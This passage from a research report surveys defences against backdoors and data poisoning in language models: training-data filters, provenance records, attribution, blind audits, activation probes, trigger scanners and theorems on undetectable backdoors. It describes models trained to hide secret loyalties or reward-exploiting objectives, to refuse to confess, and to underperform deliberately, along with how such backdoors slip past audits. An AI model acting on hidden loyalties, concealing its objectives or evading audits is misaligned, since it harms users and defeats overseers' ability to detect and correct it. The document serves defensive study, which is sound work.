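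Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, considered an attacker whose position resembles a labelling contractor's. This attacker contributes a small part of an SFT dataset and wants the finished model to reveal questions that other people contributed. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried a range of existing filters. Most of the configurations found no poison at all. The best achieved an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison that a filter catches, *R*, with the share of its flags that are correct, *P*:

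*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A filter that caught 38 of the 100 poisoned examples and also flagged 62 clean ones would score about the same. It would leave 62 poisoned examples in the data, more than some backdoors in earlier experiments required.

Language models are better at finding poisoned training examples when the poison is openly harmful. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, for example, between a third and five-sevenths of the few examples that a model rated most suspicious were poisoned.

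*TraceGuard* (2026) reports the highest detection rate of these tests, for a filter that inspects pairs of images and captions. The filter caught 98.44% of the poison on average, with a false-alarm rate of 5.38%, while the strongest rival caught 46.90%, with a false-alarm rate of 23.04%. These results suggest that good filters are possible, but images and captions have relationships that a filter can check and that a text conversation lacks. The filter also removed about 5% of a collection that contained no poison, so a developer could not have told from the number of removals that there had been no attack.

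| Study | What the method judged | Method | Poison or attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egler and colleagues | Whole fine-tuning jobs | AI agent that reads the data | 23.1%; 43.1% | 1%; 5% |
| Egler and colleagues | Whole fine-tuning jobs | AI agent with every tool | 56.2%; 60.1% | 1%; 5% |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Text examples | Perplexity filter | 2.8% in one task; none in two | Up to 5% |
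| Furukawa and Oprea | Text examples | Best of several filters | Less than half (F1 of 0.378) | Not stated |
| *TraceGuard* | Images with captions | Combination of several measures | 98.44% | 5.38% |

### Planting test examples

An insider might be able to weaken a filter by replacing it with a worse version, raising its threshold or tampering with the data used to develop it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend what they call canary testing, in which the developer adds known bad examples to the data and checks that the filter flags them. If it misses too many, the developer should investigate the filter before trusting its other results.

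A test needs enough planted examples to reveal that someone has weakened a filter. If a filter that caught 99% of bad examples now catches only 90%, it will still flag all the planted examples in a test of 10 about 35% of the time. In a test of 500, the original filter would miss about five and the weakened one about 50, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Whoever runs this test should keep a list of the planted examples so that every one can be removed before training, since any left in would actually poison the data. The list should be private so that the filter's maintainers can't use it to recognise the examples.

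The same method can test human reviewers. If they notice 12 of 20 planted examples, the developer can estimate that they recognise about 60% of that kind of poison and choose a sample size accordingly.

But these tests measure performance only on kinds of poison that the developer already knows about. A filter could catch every planted example and still miss a new kind. It would also pass if an insider had changed it to miss only a few particular examples.

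### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Sometimes the developer notices the behaviour before finding the training examples that taught it. The garden centre's staff might, for example, see the model recommend turnips to someone who had mentioned a lighthouse. Data attribution tries to find the examples responsible by ranking the training data according to how strongly each example pushed the model towards the behaviour. The employee's 50 examples should then appear near the top.

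Removing an example and retraining the model would measure that example's effect directly, but doing this for every example would take too much compute. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes influence functions, which avoid retraining by estimating how the model's output would change if one example were added or removed. Many such methods rely on each example's gradient. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that this is hard in a large model because the effect of one example is spread so thinly over billions of weights that the signal is weak compared with the noise.

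Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activity instead. They studied Olmo 2, an open model that its developers had trained with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. The researchers started with prompts that the model answered differently before and after DPO. They fed both answers through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted one pattern of activity from the other. The result is a list of numbers, **v**, that represents the change in behaviour. For each preference pair *d*, they subtracted the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the preferred one, which gave a second list, **u**. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

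score(*d*) = (**v** · **u**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**u**‖).

A score near 1 means training on the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the change in behaviour, and a score near −1 means training pushes it in the opposite direction.

This method revealed a problem in the released model that resembled a backdoor, although nobody had planted it. The model complied with about 7% of harmful requests that also contained a harmless instruction about the format of the answer, but it nearly always refused those without one. In most of the highest-scoring training pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. These pairs had the same form as the reversed labels in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, but an automatic grading process had produced them by mistake.

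To check that these pairs had caused the behaviour, the researchers removed the 30,000 with the highest scores and repeated the DPO training. The rate of harmful answers fell from 7.63% to 2.86%, compared with 6.67% when they removed 30,000 pairs at random. Swapping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs instead of removing them lowered the rate to 1.66%.

Their method cost about $30 to rank the whole dataset, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that rated how toxic each answer was. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, however, the language model's ranking reduced harmful answers the most, to 3.48%, compared with 5.13% for theirs. Performance at small removal sizes matters for poisoning because an insider may have added only a few dozen examples, which an investigator needs to find among the first few hundred results. The study did not measure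 how well any of the methods would do that.

Attribution also requires an example of the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri found one without knowing what to look for. They compared a random sample of users' prompts with a random sample of training pairs and grouped the ones that matched. This worked because users often ask for answers in a particular format, so the condition that caused the behaviour appeared in ordinary prompts. A private trigger almost certainly would not appear in them, so this method would not reveal the behaviour.

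A developer might get around this by starting from a behaviour it fears. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that poison is easier to find when defenders know which payload to look for, such as insecure code or favouritism towards a hostile state, and that there may be few catastrophic behaviours. For example, an auditor could write answers that favour a company's chief executive, then search for training examples that make the model more likely to give such answers. The auditor would not need to know the trigger, but would miss any payload that nobody had listed.

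The most effective repair in the Olmo 2 study depended on knowing where the data came from. Twenty language models had written the answers, and some had written far more than their share of the highest-scoring ones. With the best ranking method, removing all the data from the four worst models reduced harmful answers to 1.17%, a lower rate than removing or relabelling individual pairs achieved. If a dataset recorded who wrote or labelled each example, an investigator could look for an unusual contributor in the same way.

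### When the content gives no warning

Some poisoned data might not look suspicious even to the most careful reader. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that another model wrote, even though the data seems unrelated to that trait. Inductive backdoors arise from training examples that are each harmless on their own. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 data-level defences against a form of poisoning, and none reliably stopped it.

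Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects any of these methods in training data. Filters are still useful because an insider may well choose a cruder method, but a clean result does not prove that the data is clean. Draganov and colleagues recommend supplementing inspections of the whole dataset with provenance checks and audits of the finished model.

### Comparing the data with its provenance record

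A provenance record shows where each example came from and who has changed it since. For the garden centre, an entry might list the contractor who wrote an answer, the date, the task it was written for and the person who accepted it. It would also contain a hash of the example's exact text. Before training, the developer recalculates every hash and compares the dataset with the record. Someone then has to account for any example that has no entry or whose hash does not match.

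Comparing the training file with the record of what was added can expose poisoned examples even if they look harmless. Suppose the insider pasted the 250 poisoned examples directly into the final file. The record would list 499,750 examples and the file would contain 500,000, so all 250 would stand out, even if each was a sensible answer about roses. Recording the reason for each addition can help too. If a batch was recorded as improving advice on pruning and 50 of its examples mention lighthouses, a reviewer can ask why, whether or not the answers seem harmful.

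The record has to be nearly complete. If careless logging left 1% of the clean examples without a proper entry, the developer would have to investigate about 5,000 clean examples along with the 250 poisoned ones, which is no better than the hypothetical filter with a 1% false-alarm rate. Ordinary processing causes a similar problem. For instance, converting the data to a common format in the Amazon run would have changed every hash. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend also logging each filter and conversion, so that an auditor could repeat the steps on the original data and check that they produce the same file.

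Provenance also makes other methods more useful. Suppose 100 contractors wrote 5,000 examples each, and one of them wrote all 250 poisoned ones. After finding one poisoned example, an auditor could read 60 more by the same contractor and have about a 95% chance of seeing another. Reading 60 more from the whole dataset would give only a 3% chance.

Banerjee and Aarne argue for provenance records but report no trial in which auditors used one to catch poisoned examples. The detection rate of these records is therefore unknown, and would depend heavily on how the insider added the examples. A record would expose an engineer who edited the data file directly, unless they could also edit the record, so it needs tamper-resistant storage. An intruder using a stolen password would leave a complete entry under an innocent person's name.

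Data from outside the company is harder to trace. For a public dataset, the record may show only which version the developer downloaded and when. For text written by a language model, the record can include the model and the prompt, but it cannot show whether someone had already tampered with that model. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to examine purchased data more closely and note that suppliers still need better ways to prove that nobody has altered it.

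The most important gap is poisoned data that arrives through the proper channel. If a labelling contractor writes a poisoned answer as part of an assigned task, the record will correctly show the name, date and purpose. The same is true if a researcher submits a poisoned batch and a colleague approves it after a quick look. The record would help investigators identify the person later, and the risk of being identified might discourage some insiders. But if the example also looks harmless, neither the filter nor the record gives the developer a reason to remove it before training.

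## Tests of audits that inspect the finished model

When checks on the training data find nothing, the developer can still look for a backdoor in the trained model. A black-box audit uses only the model's outputs. A white-box audit also uses the model's weights and its activations (the numbers the network calculates internally as it processes text).

The simplest black-box audit is to ask many ordinary questions, and this can work if the trigger is common enough. Suppose one in 10,000 of the garden centre's test questions happens to mention a lighthouse, and the backdoor works 90% of the time. After *n* questions, the chance that the turnip advice has appeared at least once is

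1 − (1 − 0.9/10,000)ⁿ.

The chance of hitting the trigger is about 59% after 10,000 questions and 99% after 51,000, which a program could easily send, though someone would still have to notice that the advice was odd. But if the trigger were five words picked at random from a list of 20,000, each guess would have about one chance in 3 × 10²¹ of being right. Auditors therefore try to make the model reveal the backdoor, or look for traces of it in the weights and activations.

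### Blind audits

Researchers test these methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour and a second team, which does not know what it is, tries to identify it. The organisers may only let the second team talk to the model, or they may also give it the weights or the training data.

In an early test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the hidden objective. Tools that break a model's activations down into recognisable concepts could recover the objective, but asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions.

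Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team that has learned the answer cannot take the same test again. An objective of this kind can also influence many responses, so auditors have more chances to notice it than they would a narrow trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a less successful exercise from the same year, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

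### Questioning models that have a secret loyalty

In May 2026, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger published *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, an audit test closer to the insider problem. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts, such as violence or sabotage, when a user with extreme views wanted to help one particular politician. Each model encouraged such acts in about 70% of 200 conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of conversations that did not, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

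The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they tried five techniques, such as asking directly, writing the start of the model's answer, and letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own. They tried each technique 30 times, so each percentage below comes from 150 attempts on one model.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
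| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The above, and when this loyalty activates | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and whom this one favours | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both when it activates and whom it favours | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing when the loyalty activates did not help by itself. An auditor who knew this could have posed as an extremist, but would also have had to name the right politician. Knowing who the politician was helped a little.

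Even these low rates may overstate how well the method works. A language model first judged whether each attempt had succeeded. People then checked its 106 positive verdicts against the true loyalty and found only 71 correct. Models under this kind of pressure often invent secret loyalties that satisfy the questioner, and a real auditor would not know the true loyalty to check confessions against.

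Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that holds long conversations with a model and scores them for worrying behaviour. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level. At the first three levels, the loyalty never appeared, and the scores were close to those of the original Qwen models. With full knowledge of the loyalty, Petri drew it out in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so the result for that size is weak evidence that Petri detected the loyalty.

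An auditor with a list of suspects can do better by comparing them. When the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model prompts that described the whole loyalty, it revealed one to the right politician in 18% of attempts. With four other politicians' names in the same prompts, the rate was 4% to 8%. Searching this way gets expensive, because the auditor has to test every suspect under every plausible condition. With 200 suspects, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would take

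200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000

conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search prohibitive. A frontier company could perhaps afford one this size before a major release, especially if it began with obvious beneficiaries such as its own executives. It would be harder to make sure that the list of 50 conditions included the right one.

### Finding the same loyalty in the training data

The researchers also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on data in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the examples were poisoned. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations that should activate it. Questioning the models was even less effective than before. Auditors who knew the politician's identity succeeded once in 150 attempts on each of the first two models and never on the third.

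Having Claude Haiku 4.5 read the data worked better. It rated 100 random conversations from each dataset on a five-point scale of concern. Of the conversations with the highest rating, five of seven were poisoned in the dataset with 12.5% poison, three of five at 6.25%, and one of three at 3.125%.

The share fell because the datasets contained less poison. In each dataset, Haiku gave the top rating to two clean conversations, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. A random hundred conversations should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones respectively, so the top rating seems to have caught between a third and a half of them. These numbers are very small and allow only a rough projection. If Haiku caught 40% of the 250 poisoned examples in a dataset of 500,000, it would flag 100 of them, along with about 10,000 clean ones at the same false-alarm rate.

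A loyalty may leave far more poisoned data to find than that. In the same study, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed response worked every time after about 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach its 70%. However, the poisoned conversations encouraged political violence, which is much easier to spot than quiet favouritism towards a seed merchant.

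### A benchmark of hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to make blind audits repeatable. It contains 56 models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours between them. One of the behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour to some models with example conversations and to others with documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

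An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 replaces the human auditors. It investigates a model using one extra tool at a time, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent does 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. With ordinary conversation alone, it named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied passages, had the audited model continue them without the usual chat format, and gave all the results to the agent. When the agent had to write the passages itself, the technique brought no improvement, partly because the agent never tried it in two-thirds of the runs. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. One of them, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. With this tool, models reported faults they did not have, and the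 agent wasted time on these false leads.

Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. An insider who adds poisoned demonstrations to an SFT dataset also trains the model on examples, so the result for the hardest group is probably the better guide to how well an audit would detect that kind of backdoor.

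The behaviour most like a backdoor was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and normal feedback to everybody else. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when a second model helped the agent prompt the audited model to write users' messages, the audited model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A model can therefore reveal its trigger by imitating users in its training data, although a rare trigger might not appear as readily.

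These success rates come without a false-alarm rate. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent knows there is something to find. A developer auditing a new model would also need to know how often the agent confidently reports a planted behaviour in a clean one.

### Reading the model's activations

A linear probe is a very simple detector that reads activations. If **h** is the list of activations at one point in the network, the probe multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

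score = **w** · **h**.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. They chose **w** by comparing the activations produced by contrasting pairs of text, and this worked even with general pairs unrelated to the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports their result as an AUROC above 99%. This means that, more than 99% of the time, the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the model is about to misbehave than to a randomly chosen case in which it is not.

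AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how many false alarms the probe would raise at the threshold a developer chose. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 100,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles 10 million requests a day. The probe also needs an input that activates the backdoor. An auditor who cannot guess the trigger therefore cannot use the probe to find the backdoor, but a developer could run the probe on live traffic and might catch the attacker's first use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that the signal might differ in other model families or in a backdoor designed with the probe in mind.

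*LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria in Paris, examined what a trigger does inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Certain features in the activations separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers had used the known triggers to find those features. They also found that a feature that recognises the trigger may not control the response, so switching it off might leave the backdoor working.

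### Scanning for an unknown trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft released a method meant to recover a backdoor's trigger without prior knowledge of it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers used in chats to make it reproduce pieces of memorised text. It then picks out phrases from that text and tests each one as a possible trigger.

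The tests look for two signs. One is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of a prompt influences the next word. A trigger draws attention to itself almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The other is a sudden loss of variety in the output, which the scanner measures as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th possible next word. If 100 words are equally likely, *H* is about 6.6 bits. If the trigger gives one of them a probability of 99% and the others share the rest equally, *H* falls to about 0.15 bits.

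The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because incomplete or slightly wrong versions often work too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this with tests in which words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful responses. Finally, the scanner ranks its candidate triggers, and an auditor can try the highest-ranked ones on the model.

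Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In its announcement, the company calls the false-positive rate low but gives no figure. It says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. On models that wrote insecure code, where the response varies, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six cases, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. A secret loyalty would be even harder to detect, since it may have no fixed trigger phrase or response.

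The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested this on a backdoor of their own in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) and found only weak evidence of memorisation. A backdoor written directly into the weights, as in Lazarus, may leave even less to extract.

Other researchers start with the payload and try to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the payload and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as a date, rather than an arbitrary string. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. Both approaches would be most useful after an incident, when the developer has seen the payload and wants to know what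 triggered it.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues do not need to know either the trigger or the payload. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. The copy learns how the suspect handles everyday requests, but it has no opportunity to learn the backdoor because the trigger is absent from those prompts. The auditors then give both models a new prompt *x* and add up the differences over all layers *l*:

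*s*(*x*) = Σₗ ‖**h**ₗ(copy, *x*) − **h**ₗ(suspect, *x*)‖.

A high score means the suspect model does something on that prompt that the copy did not learn. In the garden-centre model, questions about roses should score low and questions about lighthouses should score high. Questions about harbours might also score a little higher than usual, so the auditor would know where to look next.

The researchers tested this on eight models with planted backdoors, using the same 518 groups of prompts each time. They measured how near the top of the ranking the relevant groups came, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ranking the groups by a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activations got 0.40 to 0.85, while random rankings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. The difference was larger among the ten highest-ranked groups, where this method got 0.30 to 0.74 and random rankings got about 0.01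 or 0.02.

It is less certain how well this would work on a private trigger. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups on topics close to the triggers. Those groups mattered because the signal fades quickly as prompts become less similar to the trigger. In one model, prompts containing the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above normal, while similar prompts that did not activate the backdoor scored only 3.7 above. If none of the auditor's prompts resemble the trigger, there may be no signal. The method also ranks prompts but does not determine whether the model has a backdoor, and even a clean model has a top-ranked prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues tried training a model to avoid detection and found that this also weakened the backdoor.

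Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, compare models differently. They report that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily than a clean model does. Their test therefore gives both models a set of artificial triggers and responses, and measures how badly each predicts the responses. It flags the suspect if

*L*(clean) − *L*(suspect) > *τ*,

where *L* is the prediction error and *τ* is a threshold that the auditor sets. The two models might also differ for innocent reasons, such as additional training, so much depends on how similar the clean model is and where the auditor puts the threshold.

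A developer has the checkpoint from before the stage it is investigating, which is a better reference than any public model. With that reference, Haselhorst and colleagues' copy would have less ordinary training to catch up on. But the auditor could miss a backdoor from an earlier stage, as it could when comparing weights.

### Giving the auditor the data as well as the models

The AI agent that Egler and colleagues built could read the fine-tuning data, query both the fine-tuned model and the original, and run a standard set of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to a suspected attack, for example by adding a phrase it had found in the data.

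| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted harmful requests | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Every tool | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Talking to the models was almost useless without the training data, even though the agent could compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Most of the eight attacks had no effect until someone prompted the model in a specific way, which the agent could learn from the data. One attacker had taught the model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The agent learned the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask both models for something dangerous. The original model gave a confused reply,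 but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer. The agent also found a backdoor trigger in another dataset and confirmed that it switched off the model's refusals.

More tools did not always improve detection. When the agent had the data, questions, adapted requests and a tool that summarised the whole dataset, but could not run code, it detected 4.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 59.5% at a rate of 5%. With so few audits of harmless jobs, a few very high scores among them can raise the threshold enough to exclude most of the attacks. A persistent agent can also prompt a harmless model into bad behaviour and then report it as dangerous.

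The attackers in this experiment were customers, so the original model was assumed to be trustworthy. An insider may have changed the original model too. The insider may also have changed the model through the grader or the weights, in which case the training data would contain no clue to the trigger.

### What outside and internal auditors can use

Egler and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor's access matters at least as much as their skill. The table shows the access each kind of auditor would usually have, although a developer could give an outsider more.

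| Evidence | Outsider who can only query the model | Outsider with the weights | Developer's own auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to chosen prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints from earlier stages | No | If the developer shares them | Yes |
| Training data, graders and reward settings | No | If the developer shares them | Yes |
| Logs and provenance records | No | If the developer shares them | Yes |

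An outsider in the first column can use only the methods that found nothing in Lamerton and Roger's first three levels. An outsider with the weights can also run Microsoft's scanner, use probes or compare the model with a public one. Looking for an edit like Lazarus by subtracting one set of weights from another requires the earlier checkpoints, and doing what Egler and colleagues' agent did requires the data.

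The developer's own auditor has the most evidence but may lack independence. The insider may be a colleague who knows which tests the auditor runs, or an executive who can influence the review. An outside auditor is harder to influence but has to trust the developer to hand over the right model. Comparing the hash of the audited file with the hash of the one that serves customers would reduce that need for trust, but it would not prove that the accompanying data and logs were complete.

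### How test backdoors differ from real ones

Some features of these experiments probably make the backdoors easier to find than real ones would be. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short, separate round of fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this changes a small and recognisable part of the model's activations, so their models may be easier to audit than models that developed a behaviour more diffusely. An insider might instead scatter the examples through a large dataset, and several more stages of training might follow. The payloads also tend to be conspicuous, such as a fixed phrase or a call for violence, and the auditors in a blind audit know that there is something to find.

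Other features make the tests harder than a real audit. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to keep their behaviour secret, the models often disclosed it when asked. An insider who skipped this training might leave a model that does the same, at least if it can describe its own behaviour accurately. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into their model was also unusually precise. A cruder version of their 7-billion-parameter model also acted on behalf of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, which would have given testers more ways to discover it. The investigations were also short. The AuditBench agent had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens, while a developer with a serious suspicion could investigate for weeks and use a much stronger model.

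Ordinary models have unplanned oddities, which complicate audits both in tests and in practice. An audit can reveal a habit like Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, but not whether someone intended it.

A developer could reduce the uncertainty by running blind audits on its own models. It would use its real pipeline to plant harmless test backdoors in some copies of a model and leave other copies clean, without telling the auditors which were which. Including clean copies would let the developer measure false alarms as well as detections, but it would need many of them for an accurate measurement. Even if the auditors cleared 20 out of 20 clean copies, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%.

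## Theorems on detecting backdoors and proving how a model was trained

The audits in these experiments missed many planted backdoors, but a better method might have found them. Cryptographers have shown that certain simple kinds of model can contain backdoors that no possible test can detect. The implications for language models are less clear. One response is to check the training run instead of searching the finished model.

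### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves the best-known result, that a dishonest trainer can deliver a model with a backdoor that no test can detect in a reasonable amount of time. The paper's example is a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount. If the bank checks the model's accuracy, it will find nothing wrong.

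More exactly, let *h* be a model from honest training and *h*′ a backdoored one. A test *T* outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|Pr[*T*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1]| ≤ negl(*λ*).

Here *λ* is a security parameter, similar to the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(*λ*) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*λ* as *λ* grows. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *λ*. An efficient test that flagged 90% of the backdoored models would therefore also flag almost exactly 90% of the clean ones.

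The black-box version of the theorem, in which the tester can only ask the model questions, covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Without the key, a tester cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Someone who reads the weights might still notice an unusual mechanism, because the researchers did not try to hide it.

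In the white-box version, the tester also has the weights and the training data. The proof covers two kinds of small network with a single hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never trains. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve, as does some encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For the other, it assumes that faint patterns planted in random data are hard to find. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed code on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

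In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn told them of a weakness in the white-box result. In the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than the trainer's, so the backdoor gives the trainer no power that others lack, even though it may be impossible to detect.

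### What carries over to language models

Neither version proves that a language model can have an undetectable backdoor. The white-box proof requires a random layer that nobody trains, but developers normally train every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training. The backdoors' payload is also much simpler than a secret loyalty, since it only changes a classifier's output.

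The black-box version is more relevant. It shows that a backdoor can require a key that no tester will guess, as the one in XZ Utils did. Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. An insider would need write access to the weights to do this, and questioning the model would be a poor way to find such a backdoor.

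Two later theorems extend the white-box result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if honest training also ends with obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues call constructions of this kind far from practical. A company that does not normally obfuscate its models would also have good reason to investigate an obfuscated one.

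Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem applies to deep networks and holds however much computing power the tester has. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the difference in the formula above is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. For *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100 this is 10%, so a tester who is equally likely to see a clean or a backdoored model could identify it correctly at most 55% of the time. But the theorem again requires a random, untrained first layer. It also requires that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range and that the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Text can meet the input condition, but ordinary language models do not meet the first-layer condition. The backdoor also only lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical.

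| Theorem | What the tester can see | Models covered | Unproven assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Answers | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one random, untrained hidden layer | Certain lattice problems are hard, or faint planted patterns are hard to find |
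| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Weights | Networks and language models that the developer obfuscates | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a random, untrained first layer and the other restrictions above | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the claim that only the trainer can exploit the backdoor |

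### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A developer who can recognise a backdoor's trigger when somebody uses it may not need to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this problem as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses an ordinary model, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker builds a backdoored model that differs from the ordinary one on the trigger, but on no more than a share *ε* of inputs overall. The defender receives either the ordinary model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must work out which.

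With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the available models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The defender trains many replacement models, each on a small sample of the suspect model's answers, and has them vote on the input. A small sample will probably contain none of the inputs on which the attacker changed the model's answer, so the replacements tend to give the ordinary answer. If the suspect model gives a different answer, the input is probably a trigger.

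This guarantee is of little use for a large language model. With billions of weights, *d* is probably in the billions too, so the theorem covers only extremely rare triggers, and the general method takes impractically long. Christiano and colleagues also proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that can be learned efficiently from examples, but that none exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist. Nobody has shown which of these results better describes trained language models.

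The game also prevents the attacker from choosing the trigger, because otherwise undetectable backdoors would be too easy to plant, but a real insider can choose one. However, a real developer has information that the defender in the game lacks, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might be enough to find a trigger even in an obfuscated model.

### Backdoors planted only through data

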